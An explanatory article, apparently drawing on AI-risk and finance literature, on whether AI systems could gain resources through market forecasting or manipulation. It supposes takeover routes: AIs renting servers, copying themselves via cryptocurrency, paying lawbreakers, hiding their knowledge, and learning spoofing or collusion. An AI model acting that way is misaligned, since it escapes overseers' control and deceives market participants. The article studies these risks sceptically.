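# Whether AI systems could profit by manipulating financial markets, and what limits them

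## The claim, and how a market sets a price

Financial markets are venues, now mostly electronic, where people and firms trade shares, bonds, currencies and contracts tied to them. Some accounts of dangerous AI assume that a system much more capable than people could make a great deal of money in these markets, either by forecasting prices better than anyone else or by manipulating them. Market manipulation means acting to create a false price, or a false impression of supply, demand or value, usually for profit. Sceptics doubt that either method would make as much money as these accounts assume.

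The best-known statement of the claim appeared on 1 May 2014 in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that one could imagine such technology "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders". They wrote of manipulation only in connection with leaders, and did not explain how AI would outsmart markets or how much money it could make.

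Money matters in accounts of AI takeover mainly for what it buys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the abilities an AI would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, lists economic productivity among six "superpowers", alongside hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes much less capable AIs, of roughly human ability. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first of them could run several hundred million copies for about a year. Some would have the skills of quantitative traders, who trade using statistical models. The AIs could use their earnings to rent servers,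 buy property and recruit human allies.

Karnofsky concedes that it is hard to say how fast such a population could make money by trading. One difficulty is that multiplying one trader's pay by the number of traders would overstate the total, because copies of one system would tend to find the same opportunities and compete for the same profits.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that an AI could use money to buy or rent computing power, run more copies of itself, and pay people, including people willing to break the law. But he cautions that how much money it could get would depend on its starting position, its abilities, and the constraints and competition it faced. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes how an AI agent with access to digital currency could use it to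 rent virtual machines and install copies of itself on them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the limits of the general argument for wanting resources. If an agent's goal and surroundings stay fixed, gaining new options cannot worsen the best result it can expect, because it can still do whatever it would have done before. The new options might not improve that result, though, and the argument holds only if the old options stay available on the same terms. Trading rarely meets that condition, since it ties up capital, can lose it, and leaves records.

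### The sceptical reply

The claim faces four objections: prices are already efficient, opponents adapt, markets are too complex to predict, and producing things pays better. A reader can accept some and reject others.

An efficient market is one whose prices already reflect available information, so traders cannot predictably beat it. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, illustrates this with an example. Suppose nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario and Nintendo shares sold for a dollar. The first hedge fund to discover the game would buy shares, pushing the price up until no profit was left in the discovery. One piece of knowledge therefore yields a limited amount of money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that efficiency is relative to a trader's abilities.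 A market that almost no human can beat might still contain errors that a more capable trader could see, and some of their friends made money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. The argument does not establish how many such insights an AI would have.

Other traders respond to any strategy that works. Byrne Hobart, who writes about finance, gives an example in Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*. A large, clumsy seller pushes a share down 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the pattern buys when the share is down 0.5% and waits for it to recover, so the full 1% fall no longer appears in anyone's data. A rival who notices the smaller dip can then buy when the share is down 0.45%, for a smaller profit. Hobart imagines the first trader choosing between $1 million a year with a 50% annual chance of being copied and $500,000 a year with a 20% chance.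 If copying ends the profit, the first option lasts two years on average and earns about $2 million, while the second lasts five years and earns about $2.5 million, so the trader does better by taking the smaller annual profit.

A new AI would be trading against other AIs as well as people, since automated traders are already common. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that as AI trading spreads, markets may absorb information faster but also become more crowded and more exposed to failures that many models share.

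Opponents are hard to model in a market this complex, even for a trader who knows they are there. Hobart argues that solving the market completely would require inferring how prices would look if a thousand other participants had not each traded away some part of the pattern, and then predicting how those participants would behave when their strategies failed. In the "Quant Quake" of 2007, funds that had spread borrowed money across the same set of strategies all lost money as they cut their positions at the same time. No earlier data could have taught a program exactly how that would happen. Superior intelligence does not remove such limits. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even very advanced aliens could not calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun.

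But complexity may also favour AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) considers "asymmetric understanding", a scenario in which AI agents can anticipate how humans will respond but humans cannot interpret the agents' decisions. People who cannot tell why a price moved would be reluctant to trade against the move, and markets would become less stable. Brunnermeier calls the exercise speculative and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the dangers.

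The last doubt is that an AI could use the same ability to make money in other ways. Hobart observes that the largest American fortunes come from owning software companies, especially those that sell advertising, and that a system able to predict how a rival fund's manager will react could also predict what would persuade that manager to buy a faster car. Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2014 article with three others, later wrote a story in which an AI makes its early money from online piecework and films.

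### How one purchase moves a price

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Most large exchanges match buyers and sellers of shares through an order book, a running list of traders' offers to buy or sell, each with a price and quantity. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread.

Many of the orders in a book come from market makers, firms that quote prices to buy and sell and earn the spread between them. Börse Frankfurt's *Market maker* describes these quotes as binding and the firms' task as smoothing over times when buyers and sellers do not arrive together. Market makers supply only a limited amount at each price, so several of them may have to fill one large order, potentially at different prices, according to the guide *Market Maker* from the US Securities and Exchange Commission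 (SEC), which regulates American share markets.

Take an invented company whose order book looks like this:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 150 shares at $9.99 | 100 shares at $10.01 |
| 250 shares at $9.98 | 200 shares at $10.02 |
| 400 shares at $9.95 | 300 shares at $10.05 |

The bid is $9.99, the ask is $10.01, and the midpoint between them, a common measure of the current price, is $10.00. A trader sends an order to buy 400 shares immediately at the best prices available. The order takes all 100 shares at $10.01, all 200 at $10.02, and the last 100 it needs at $10.05. The trader pays $4,010 in total, or an average of $10.025 a share.

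The cheaper offers are gone, so the lowest ask is now $10.05. The bid is still $9.99, and the midpoint has risen from $10.00 to $10.02, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. A price change caused by a trader's own buying or selling is called price impact.

On paper the buyer is ahead, since 400 shares at the latest trading price of $10.05 come to $4,020. But if the buyer sells them again and the offers to buy have not changed, 150 shares sell at $9.99 and the other 250 at $9.98, for a total of $3,993.50 and a loss of $16.50 before fees. In a real market the offers would change, and the buyer's result would depend heavily on how market makers responded. They might take the purchase as a sign that the buyer knew something and raise their quotes, or they might put new offers to sell at $10.01 and bring the price back down.

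Traders can also bet that a price will fall. In short selling, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Someone who sells 100 borrowed shares at $10 and buys them back at $8 makes $200, less the fee for the loan. If the trader buys them back at $13 instead, the loss is $300 plus the fee. There is no cap on the loss, because the price can keep rising.

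Leverage means using borrowed money, or a contract with a similar effect, to hold a larger position than one's own funds would allow. With $1,000 of savings and a $9,000 loan, a trader can hold $10,000 of shares. If the shares rise 5%, the trader gains $500, which is half the savings. If they fall 10%, the trader loses the full $1,000.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. A call option, one common kind, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a discussion of investing in expectation of advanced AI, describes options as a way to gain a lot of exposure to share prices for little money up front. It also explains an option's delta, the amount by which its price should change when the share price moves by $1. If the share rises by $1, an option with a delta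 of 0.5 should gain about 50 cents. Derivatives matter for manipulation because a trader can push a price in one market and profit from it in another. The buyer in the example lost $16.50 on the shares, but would have made an overall profit with a large enough derivative position that paid out on the $10.05 trade.

### Forecasting, pushing, deceiving and colluding

Discussions of AI and markets often run together four activities, only some of which are manipulation.

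"Outsmarting" a market most naturally means forecasting a price. A trader who works out early that a lockdown will hurt airlines and sells airline shares has not deceived anyone. The sales lower the price toward what the shares are worth.

An order moves the price when it uses up the best offers in the book, which for most traders is an unwelcome cost. Moving the price becomes manipulation when the trader buys or sells in order to create a false price, for example to make a derivative pay out. An honest investor's order for 400 shares could look identical in the order book to a manipulator's.

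Deceiving people is the clearest case of manipulation. *Market manipulation*, a page on the SEC's investor education site, lists techniques such as spreading false information about a company and rigging quotes or trades to make demand look larger or smaller than it is. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explains in the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* how a program might learn such tricks without being told to. Trading programs are good at arbitrage, such as buying a share for $30 in one market and selling it for $32 in another. A program that profits from these price gaps might learn to create them by misleading other traders.

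Traders collude when they act together instead of competing, whether by agreement or because each has learned that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Market makers who all keep their spreads wide can overcharge every customer without giving anyone a false impression of what a share is worth. That harms competition but is not manipulation in the sense used here. If the same firms together drive up a price in order to sell to latecomers, that is manipulation. Brunnermeier warns that such coordination could emerge among AI traders without communication or explicit intent. An older SEC definition, in *Manipulation*, refers to "intentional conduct designed to deceive investors", which fits a human swindler more easily than a program that learned a profitable strategy by trial and error.

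### Three questions for each route to profit

The first question is whether a strategy can make money at all. The trader who bought 400 shares raised the price and still lost money, so a manipulator needs either a reason for others to pay more afterwards or a second position that gains from the price change.

A strategy's capacity, as traders call it, is the amount of money it can use before its own price impact removes the profit. Large markets have room for large positions. NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, using figures from around 2021, puts daily trading at roughly $6 trillion in foreign exchange and $635 billion in US government bonds. But the more trading there is, the more it usually costs to move the price. Shares in very small companies are easier to manipulate, as the SEC's site notes, but there is much less money to take out of them. How much profit is enough depends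 on what the money is for. A few million dollars would rent many servers, but a factory for advanced chips costs billions, as Carlsmith points out.

Finally, a profitable strategy may still be worse than other ways an AI could get money. Carlsmith's list includes stealing, investing, selling products and services, and winning influence over people who are already rich. He notes that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company because the effort returns too little, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether trading is more like the company or the cheque depends on what the same computing time and starting capital would earn elsewhere, and on how likely each method is to get the AI caught.

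## Profiting from better forecasts

A trader who forecasts a share's value better than the market does can profit without deceiving anyone. How much the trader can profit depends on what information prices already reflect. In his 1970 review *Efficient Capital Markets*, which became the standard account, the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of the efficient market hypothesis. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody can profit by studying charts. In the semi-strong form, they also reflect public information such as company accounts and news. In the strong form, they reflect private information too, so not even a company's directors can beat the market.

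Fama found good evidence for the weak and semi-strong forms and some against the strong form. Corporate insiders could profit from what they knew, and so could specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, who saw orders that other traders could not. An AI that made money by reading public documents better than anyone else would be evidence against the semi-strong form, but one that made money by breaking into a company's servers would not.

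### Why prices leave something to find

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all information if information costs anything to gather. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to research a company, and the share price already reflects everything the research would reveal. Investors who do the research then earn the same return, before paying for it, as those who don't. So everyone stops doing it, the price no longer reflects what it would reveal, and somebody could profit by starting again.

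In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market settles between these extremes, at the point where the gain from being informed just covers its cost. Random changes in the supply of the asset hide the informed traders' activity. Without them, everyone else could infer the information from the price for free.

If an AI could do the same research for $10,000, it could profit from errors too small to cover a human analyst's pay. Once many traders had such an AI, though, the remaining errors would shrink until exploiting them earned only about what the research cost. Cheap analysis can also mislead traders. CFA Institute warns that AI systems can test vast numbers of patterns at almost no cost, and that many that look profitable will be accidents. A program that tests 10,000 worthless patterns, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, will find about 500 that seem to work.

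If Anyone Builds It gives a more exact form of Yudkowsky and Soares's point that efficiency is relative to ability. Alice is efficient relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict any of the errors in her probabilities. She may still be wrong, and a third person may be able to see how. Being somewhat better than Bob does not make her efficient, just as a somewhat better chess player still makes blunders that a weaker opponent can spot. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call the efficient market hypothesis the "inexploitable prices hypothesis", since the claim is only that certain prices are hard to exploit.

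The chess program Stockfish can improve on the moves of the champion Magnus Carlsen, which few people can do, but the comparison with markets has limits. Both chess players see the whole board, whereas a share's value depends on future events, some of them close to random. A price also combines the knowledge of many people, so an AI would have to know something they had collectively missed. Even then, relative efficiency does not measure how much that knowledge would be worth.

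### Kyle's model of an informed trade

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) does supply a figure, under simple assumptions. The one-period version of the model has three kinds of participant trading a single asset:

- An informed trader knows what the asset will turn out to be worth, v, and chooses how many shares to buy or sell, x.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random quantity, u, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Its average is zero and its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is σᵤ.
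- Market makers know only that the value has an average of p₀ and a standard deviation of √Σ₀. They see the total order, x + u, but cannot tell how much of it came from the informed trader. Competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of the value given that total.

A large total order to buy suggests that the informed trader has good news, so the market makers raise the price in proportion: p = p₀ + λ(x + u). The coefficient λ is the price impact of each extra share ordered.

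The informed trader expects the noise orders to average zero, and so expects to make (v − p₀ − λx) on each of x shares. Total expected profit is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. At that quantity, the trader's own buying moves the price halfway from p₀ to the true value, v.

The market makers know that the trader will reason this way. Writing β for 1/2λ, the number of shares the trader buys per dollar of mispricing, their best estimate of the value requires λ = βΣ₀/(β²Σ₀ + σᵤ²). Only one positive value of λ satisfies both conditions:

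λ = ½√Σ₀/σᵤ

The informed trader's expected profit, averaged over all the values the asset might have, is then ½σᵤ√Σ₀.

Take an asset that market makers value at $10, with √Σ₀ = $2 and σᵤ = 100,000 shares. Then λ is $0.00001, so every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent. Suppose the informed trader knows that the asset is worth $12. The expected results of different orders are:

| Shares bought | Expected price | Profit per share | Total profit |
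|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $10.50 | $1.50 | $75,000 |
| 100,000 | $11.00 | $1.00 | $100,000 |
| 150,000 | $11.50 | $0.50 | $75,000 |
| 200,000 | $12.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

The best order earns $100,000, and a trader who buys twice as much earns nothing. The best order would earn $400,000 if the true value were $14, and nothing if it were exactly $10. Averaged over all possible true values, the best order again earns $100,000, so perfect foresight is worth that much in this market.

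Most traders have only imperfect information about an asset's value. If a trader's signal has a correlation of 0.5 with the value, the best forecast it allows varies by half as much as the value itself, and the expected profit halves to $50,000. Going from that signal to perfect knowledge can therefore only double the profit. Doubling the amount of noise trading or the uncertainty about the asset's value would also double the profit, but greater intelligence doesn't give an AI more of either. In Kyle's continuous version of the model, a trader with perfect knowledge spreads the same trade over many small orders and earns $200,000 in this example, twice as much as with a single order.

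These results assume that market makers know how good the informed trader's signal is. Suppose they believe the correlation is 0.5, but an AI has perfect foresight. They then set λ at half the correct level, and by the same formulas the AI earns $200,000 in the one-period market, four times what they expect an informed trader to make. The market makers lose money on average until they notice and raise λ, so an AI's first months of trading could be its most profitable. It would also have good reason to hide how much it knew.

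### Repeating the trade

Kyle's formula limits the profit in one asset over one period, but an AI could trade thousands of assets at once. In this model, the profits add up as long as each asset has its own market makers and noise traders.

A $2 uncertainty on a $10 share is about right for a small drug company awaiting a trial result, but no company gets a trial result every day. Suppose instead that the uncertainty on an ordinary day is 20 cents, and that the AI's signal has a correlation of only 0.05 with the next day's value. The expected profit is then $500 per stock per day. Across 3,000 companies and 250 trading days, this comes to $375 million a year, compared with $7.5 billion for perfect foresight.

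The numbers here are invented, and the total depends on the AI having 3,000 separate insights each day. If its insight is that interest rates will rise, many shares are mispriced for the same reason, and market makers who see similar orders for hundreds of companies can work out what is going on. Rivals with similar insights would reduce the total profit further.

A discussion of the short story *Potential bottlenecks to taking over the world* on the forum LessWrong covered much of this argument. In the story, an AI explains why taking over the world would take it at least 15 years. It expects the stock market to play only a small part, because the market is "not that inefficient" and the AI has little money to start with. One commenter objected that a good artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could perhaps make 2% a day by anticipating what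 other traders would do.

A 2% daily return multiplies money by 147 over the 252 trading days of a typical year. Starting from $10,000, the AI would have about $1.5 million after one year, $216 million after two, $32 billion after three and $4.7 trillion after four. The story's author agreed that an AI could make such returns with a small account but thought they would get much harder as the account grew.

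Another commenter attributed this to the stock market's "exhaustible gradients". As in the Nintendo example, buying underpriced shares uses up the error, and a trader with more money uses it up sooner. The first commenter replied that existing traders have used up only the opportunities that existing tools can find, and that an AGI with access to Google's or Facebook's data might work out who was taking part in a drug trial and how they were doing. The reply was that such information does not change capacity. If a $10 share will be worth $20 when the results come out, there is still a finite number of shares to buy between $10 and $20.

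One reply was that an AGI could double its computing power and keep looking for underpriced companies, whereas a hedge fund cannot double its staff's thinking so easily. On this view, the AGI would run out of opportunities only when the whole market was as well informed as the AGI, which by then might control a large share of all trading. The sceptic accepted this but added that most price changes are random, or follow patterns no algorithm can find, so the supply of underpriced companies is limited.

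Both sides can be right, because one is talking about the rate of return and the other about total profit. Finite market depth in each asset rules out earning 2% a day for long, since the account would soon be too large for the pricing mistakes available to trade on, but it does not rule out a very large profit in dollars.

An AI may already have profited this way on a small scale. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. A human can usually put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced contract before the price corrects, and may need hours to find the next one. An AI can do this for hundreds of contracts a week. Alexander asked whether another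 seven months might turn the $2 million into $200 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

### The Medallion fund

The strongest evidence that automated forecasting can stay profitable for decades comes from Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. Its computers look for small statistical regularities in prices and trade on them with little human intervention. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2018. It made more than $100 billion in trading profits over that period.

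Medallion did this with trades that were each barely better than a coin toss. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, as saying that it was right on about 50.75% of its trades. If every trade wins or loses $1, the expected profit is 1.5 cents a trade. Over a million independent trades, the expected profit is $15,000 and the standard deviation is only about $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible.

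Medallion also shows that such a strategy can profitably invest only a limited amount of money. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later bought out those who remained, leaving it to employees and a few people connected with the firm. It has therefore kept the fund to roughly $10 billion, though borrowing makes the positions several times larger, and it regularly pays out the profits instead of reinvesting them. If $10 billion had kept growing at 39% a year, it would have become about $7 trillion in 20 years. The firm manages more money in other funds, which outsiders may join, but these trade more slowly and have had much more ordinary returns.

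Renaissance, a firm of about 300 people, showed that forecasting can be profitable by earning several billion dollars a year. An AI that earned as much could buy a great deal of computing power. But Renaissance went through years of losses and experiments before its fund worked well, and other traders have since had decades to compete for the opportunities it found.

### AI systems trading live

Since 2025, several groups have given trading accounts to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best known of these tests is Alpha Arena, run by the American AI lab Nof1. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes the first contest, in which six models traded cryptocurrency futures with real money. All six received the same instructions and price data, had no access to news, and could borrow up to 20 times their own capital.

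In the second contest, eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares. Each model played under four sets of rules: one plain, one that made it trade defensively, one that let it see its rivals' results, and one that allowed very high leverage. Together, the models lost about a third of their money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). In a later test, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices.

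| Test | Length | Starting capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | 6 models, $10,000 each | 2 of 6 made a profit; the best gained 22% |
| Alpha Arena, technology shares | About 2 weeks from 20 November 2025 | 8 models, $10,000 under each of 4 sets of rules | 6 of 32 accounts made a profit |
| HKU Business School, currencies | 6 weeks from April 2026 | 10 models, $100,000 each | From a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1% |

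Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won the cryptocurrency contest, and DeepSeek came second with a gain of about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, losing 63% according to Sina, or 59% based on the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The two reports also give different figures for the other three models that lost money. The six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000 by either report's figures.

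Frequent trading seems to have been part of the trouble, since every trade costs fees and the spread. In the cryptocurrency contest, Qwen made 43 trades, while Google's Gemini made 238 and lost about half its money. Grok 4.20 had the best result in the technology contest, gaining 35% with 158 trades while able to see its rivals' standings. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same rules. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told ThinkAdvisor that the models were good at research but poor at timing trades, sizing positions and weighing information.

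None of these contests lasted long enough to separate skill from luck. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies from year to year. A strategy with a ratio of 1, which is good, needs about four years of results before its average return is two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. To pass that threshold in 17 days, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio above 9.

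On 27 October 2025, midway through the cryptocurrency contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. To compare the models' results with luck, Magnus Ross's *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated traders who bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar leverage. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model. If six independent traders each had a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one would is nearly half. Prices then turned, and most of the models fell into loss. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* had also cautioned that early successes might be luck.

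Rankings have not carried over from one test to the next either. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena contest, but a later version came last in the Hong Kong test. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 such contests and found that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

The losses, like the gains, are inconclusive. The contests used general-purpose models from 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Moran told ThinkAdvisor that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have private research and better ways to carry out trades. The accounts were also tiny. A 22% gain on $10,000 would be almost no evidence of what an AI could do with $10 billion, because orders from such a small account barely move prices.

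Systems built for forecasting have better reported results. On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, had its system predict the revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. It then built a portfolio that bet on stocks that looked cheap given the forecasts and against those that looked expensive. The company says that by May 2026 the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an alpha (the return not explained by movements of the whole market) of 21% a year. A performance table elsewhere on its site, apparently covering a longer period, shows no Sharpe ratio above 1.74 and no alpha above 13.2%. The portfolio exists only on paper, and its returns leave out commissions and the cost of borrowing the 231 stocks it bet against. Because no stocks were actually bought or borrowed, the results don't show how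 much money the strategy could handle.

### Matching the best forecasters and beating the price

Forecasting tournaments offer far more data than trading contests, because an AI can answer hundreds of questions in a few months. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accuracy on questions such as who will win an election. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecast on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

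*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients, and points out that Metaculus, a forecasting website, had found its professional forecasters well ahead of AI. That lead has since shrunk. On Metaculus, the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap at 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI.

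Even a system that forecasts as well as the best people makes money only if it beats the market. A forecaster who repeats the current price of a prediction-market contract will be quite accurate but will never find a profitable trade. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had been given. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it convincingly once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

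*Beyond Brier* (2026) measures how much information LLM forecasts add to the market price of a heavily traded contract. Using 370,972 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026, it finds that combining a model's forecast with the price raises the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1%, and that this gain did not grow over the period. A trader who bet optimally on that information would increase their money by about 0.1% per bet on average, before fees and price impact. In the one round for which human forecasts were public, superforecasters added roughly ten times as much information. If that holds up with more data, forecasters with equal accuracy scores can differ widely in how much they add to the price, which is what matters most to a trader.

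The $2 million made on Kalshi is surprising given these averages but consistent with them, because a benchmark makes each forecaster answer every question, while a trader can ignore thousands of well-priced contracts and bet on the few that look mispriced. Obscure contracts are the most likely to be mispriced, but they also have the least money in them. Public results are also biased in both directions. Founders whose systems made money by luck have an incentive to publicize it, especially if they are selling forecasts. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote in a post quoted by ThinkAdvisor that no AI trading program he follows has yet shown a lasting advantage. He also expects that whoever builds the first one will stop posting about it, since trading on it would earn more than attracting followers. Public contests could therefore keep showing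 losses for some time after private systems had started making money.

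## Who loses when an AI wins

A prediction-market contract is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses, so the $2 million that an AI made on Kalshi came from other people trading there. Shares are different because companies earn profits, so all their owners can gain at once. Trading in shares is zero-sum only if one measures gains against the return of the whole market. For this measurement, Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, specifies an index that weights each company by its total value.

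In 1991, the economist William Sharpe argued that active investors must, on average, earn less than passive ones after costs. Passive investors, as he defined them, hold every share in proportion to its weight in the market, so they earn the market's return before costs. Active investors hold anything else. Because the two groups together own the whole market, active investors must also earn the market's return on average before costs, but they spend more on research and trading.

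In a hypothetical market of two companies, A is worth $600 million and B is worth $400 million. Over a year, A's shares rise 20% and B's fall 5%, so the whole market gains 10%, from $1,000 million to $1,100 million.

| Investors | Start | Holdings | End | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive investors | $400m | 60% A, 40% B | $440m | 10% |
| An AI fund | $100m | All A | $120m | 20% |
| Other active investors | $500m | 52% A, 48% B | $540m | 8% |

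The AI fund beats the market by $10 million, and the other active investors trail the market by $10 million, though they still end the year $40 million richer. If active investors spend 1% of their starting money on research and trading, their average return drops from 10% to 9%.

The same arithmetic limits how large the AI fund can grow. Suppose it had started with $500 million of the $600 million under active management. To beat the market by 10 percentage points again, it would have had to take $50 million from rivals who owned only $100 million between them.

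Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, points out that Sharpe's equality holds only if the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop companies, so even passive investors must trade regularly. An AI could therefore profit at the expense of index funds too, for example by buying shares that the funds will soon need. Pedersen concludes that active managers as a group can be worth their fees because they help direct money to the companies that can use it best, a benefit that Sharpe's calculation leaves out.

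Some people also knowingly lose money to speculators, much as they would pay for insurance. A farmer who expects to harvest 100,000 bushels of wheat might agree now to sell them for $5.90 each, even though the most likely price at harvest is $6. This costs the farmer $10,000 on average, but a price collapse can no longer ruin the farm. In *The Winners and Losers of the Zero-Sum Game*, Harris calls such people utilitarian traders because trading brings them benefits that outweigh their losses. He says markets would not exist without them, since their losses fund the winners, in a passage quoted in TurtleTrader's *What Is Zero-Sum Trading?* An AI could collect this money without cheating or outwitting anyone, but it would need enough capital to bear the farmers' risks, and it could earn no more than farmers were willing to pay.

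### Why anyone takes the other side

A trader who knows that the buyer is better informed has a good reason not to sell. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions private information leads to no trade at all. Their theorem has four premises:

- Earlier trading has already shared out goods and risks so well that no further trade could help one person without hurting another. Nobody still needs cash or insurance.
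- Traders dislike risk, or at least do not seek it.
- Traders agree on how to interpret any piece of news, even if they began with different opinions about what will happen.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Now some of the traders learn something in private. According to the theorem, the traders cannot agree on a trade that any of them would strictly prefer to doing nothing, and if they all dislike risk, they will not trade. The proof is by contradiction. If everyone would accept such a trade once the news arrived, they could all have gained by agreeing in advance to make it if such news came. Their earlier arrangements would then not have been the best available, which contradicts the first premise.

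Milgrom and Stokey use a $1 bet between two traders, here called Ann and Ben, to show why the fourth premise matters. One of five possible signals has occurred, and each trader can only narrow down which one.

| Signal | Chance that Ann wins | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
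| 5 | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Given how often each signal occurs, Ann and Ben each put their own chance of winning at two-thirds, so both want to bet. But Ben would refuse if he saw signal 1. When Ann knows that the signal is 1 or 2, she should therefore expect Ben to accept only if it is 2, which gives her a 25% chance of winning, so she should refuse. Likewise, Ann would refuse at signal 5, so Ben should refuse when he knows that the signal is 4 or 5. Both would still accept only at signal 3, where each has a 50% chance of winning, so they won't bet if they dislike risk even slightly.

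Milgrom and Stokey argue that even a trader who is small compared with the market can't profit from private information, because any attempt to use the information puts it into the price. They were responding to earlier economists, who had argued that such a trader could profit by trading at almost unchanged prices. Among the traders Milgrom and Stokey describe, an AI that everybody knew to be the best forecaster would earn nothing from its forecasts.

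Real traders do not fit the theorem's premises, and *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, which removes any need to explain how prices form. The premises still help identify who would trade with an AI. Someone who sells shares to pay for a house breaks the first premise. Two analysts who read the same company report in opposite ways break the third, and a person who never wonders why the other side is so eager to trade breaks the fourth.

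### Who loses in practice

Taiwan offers unusually good evidence on who loses from trading, because its stock exchange gave researchers a record of every trade and the identity of every trader. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses these records from 1995 to 1999. Trading cost individual investors 3.8 percentage points of return a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points. Almost all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade immediately.

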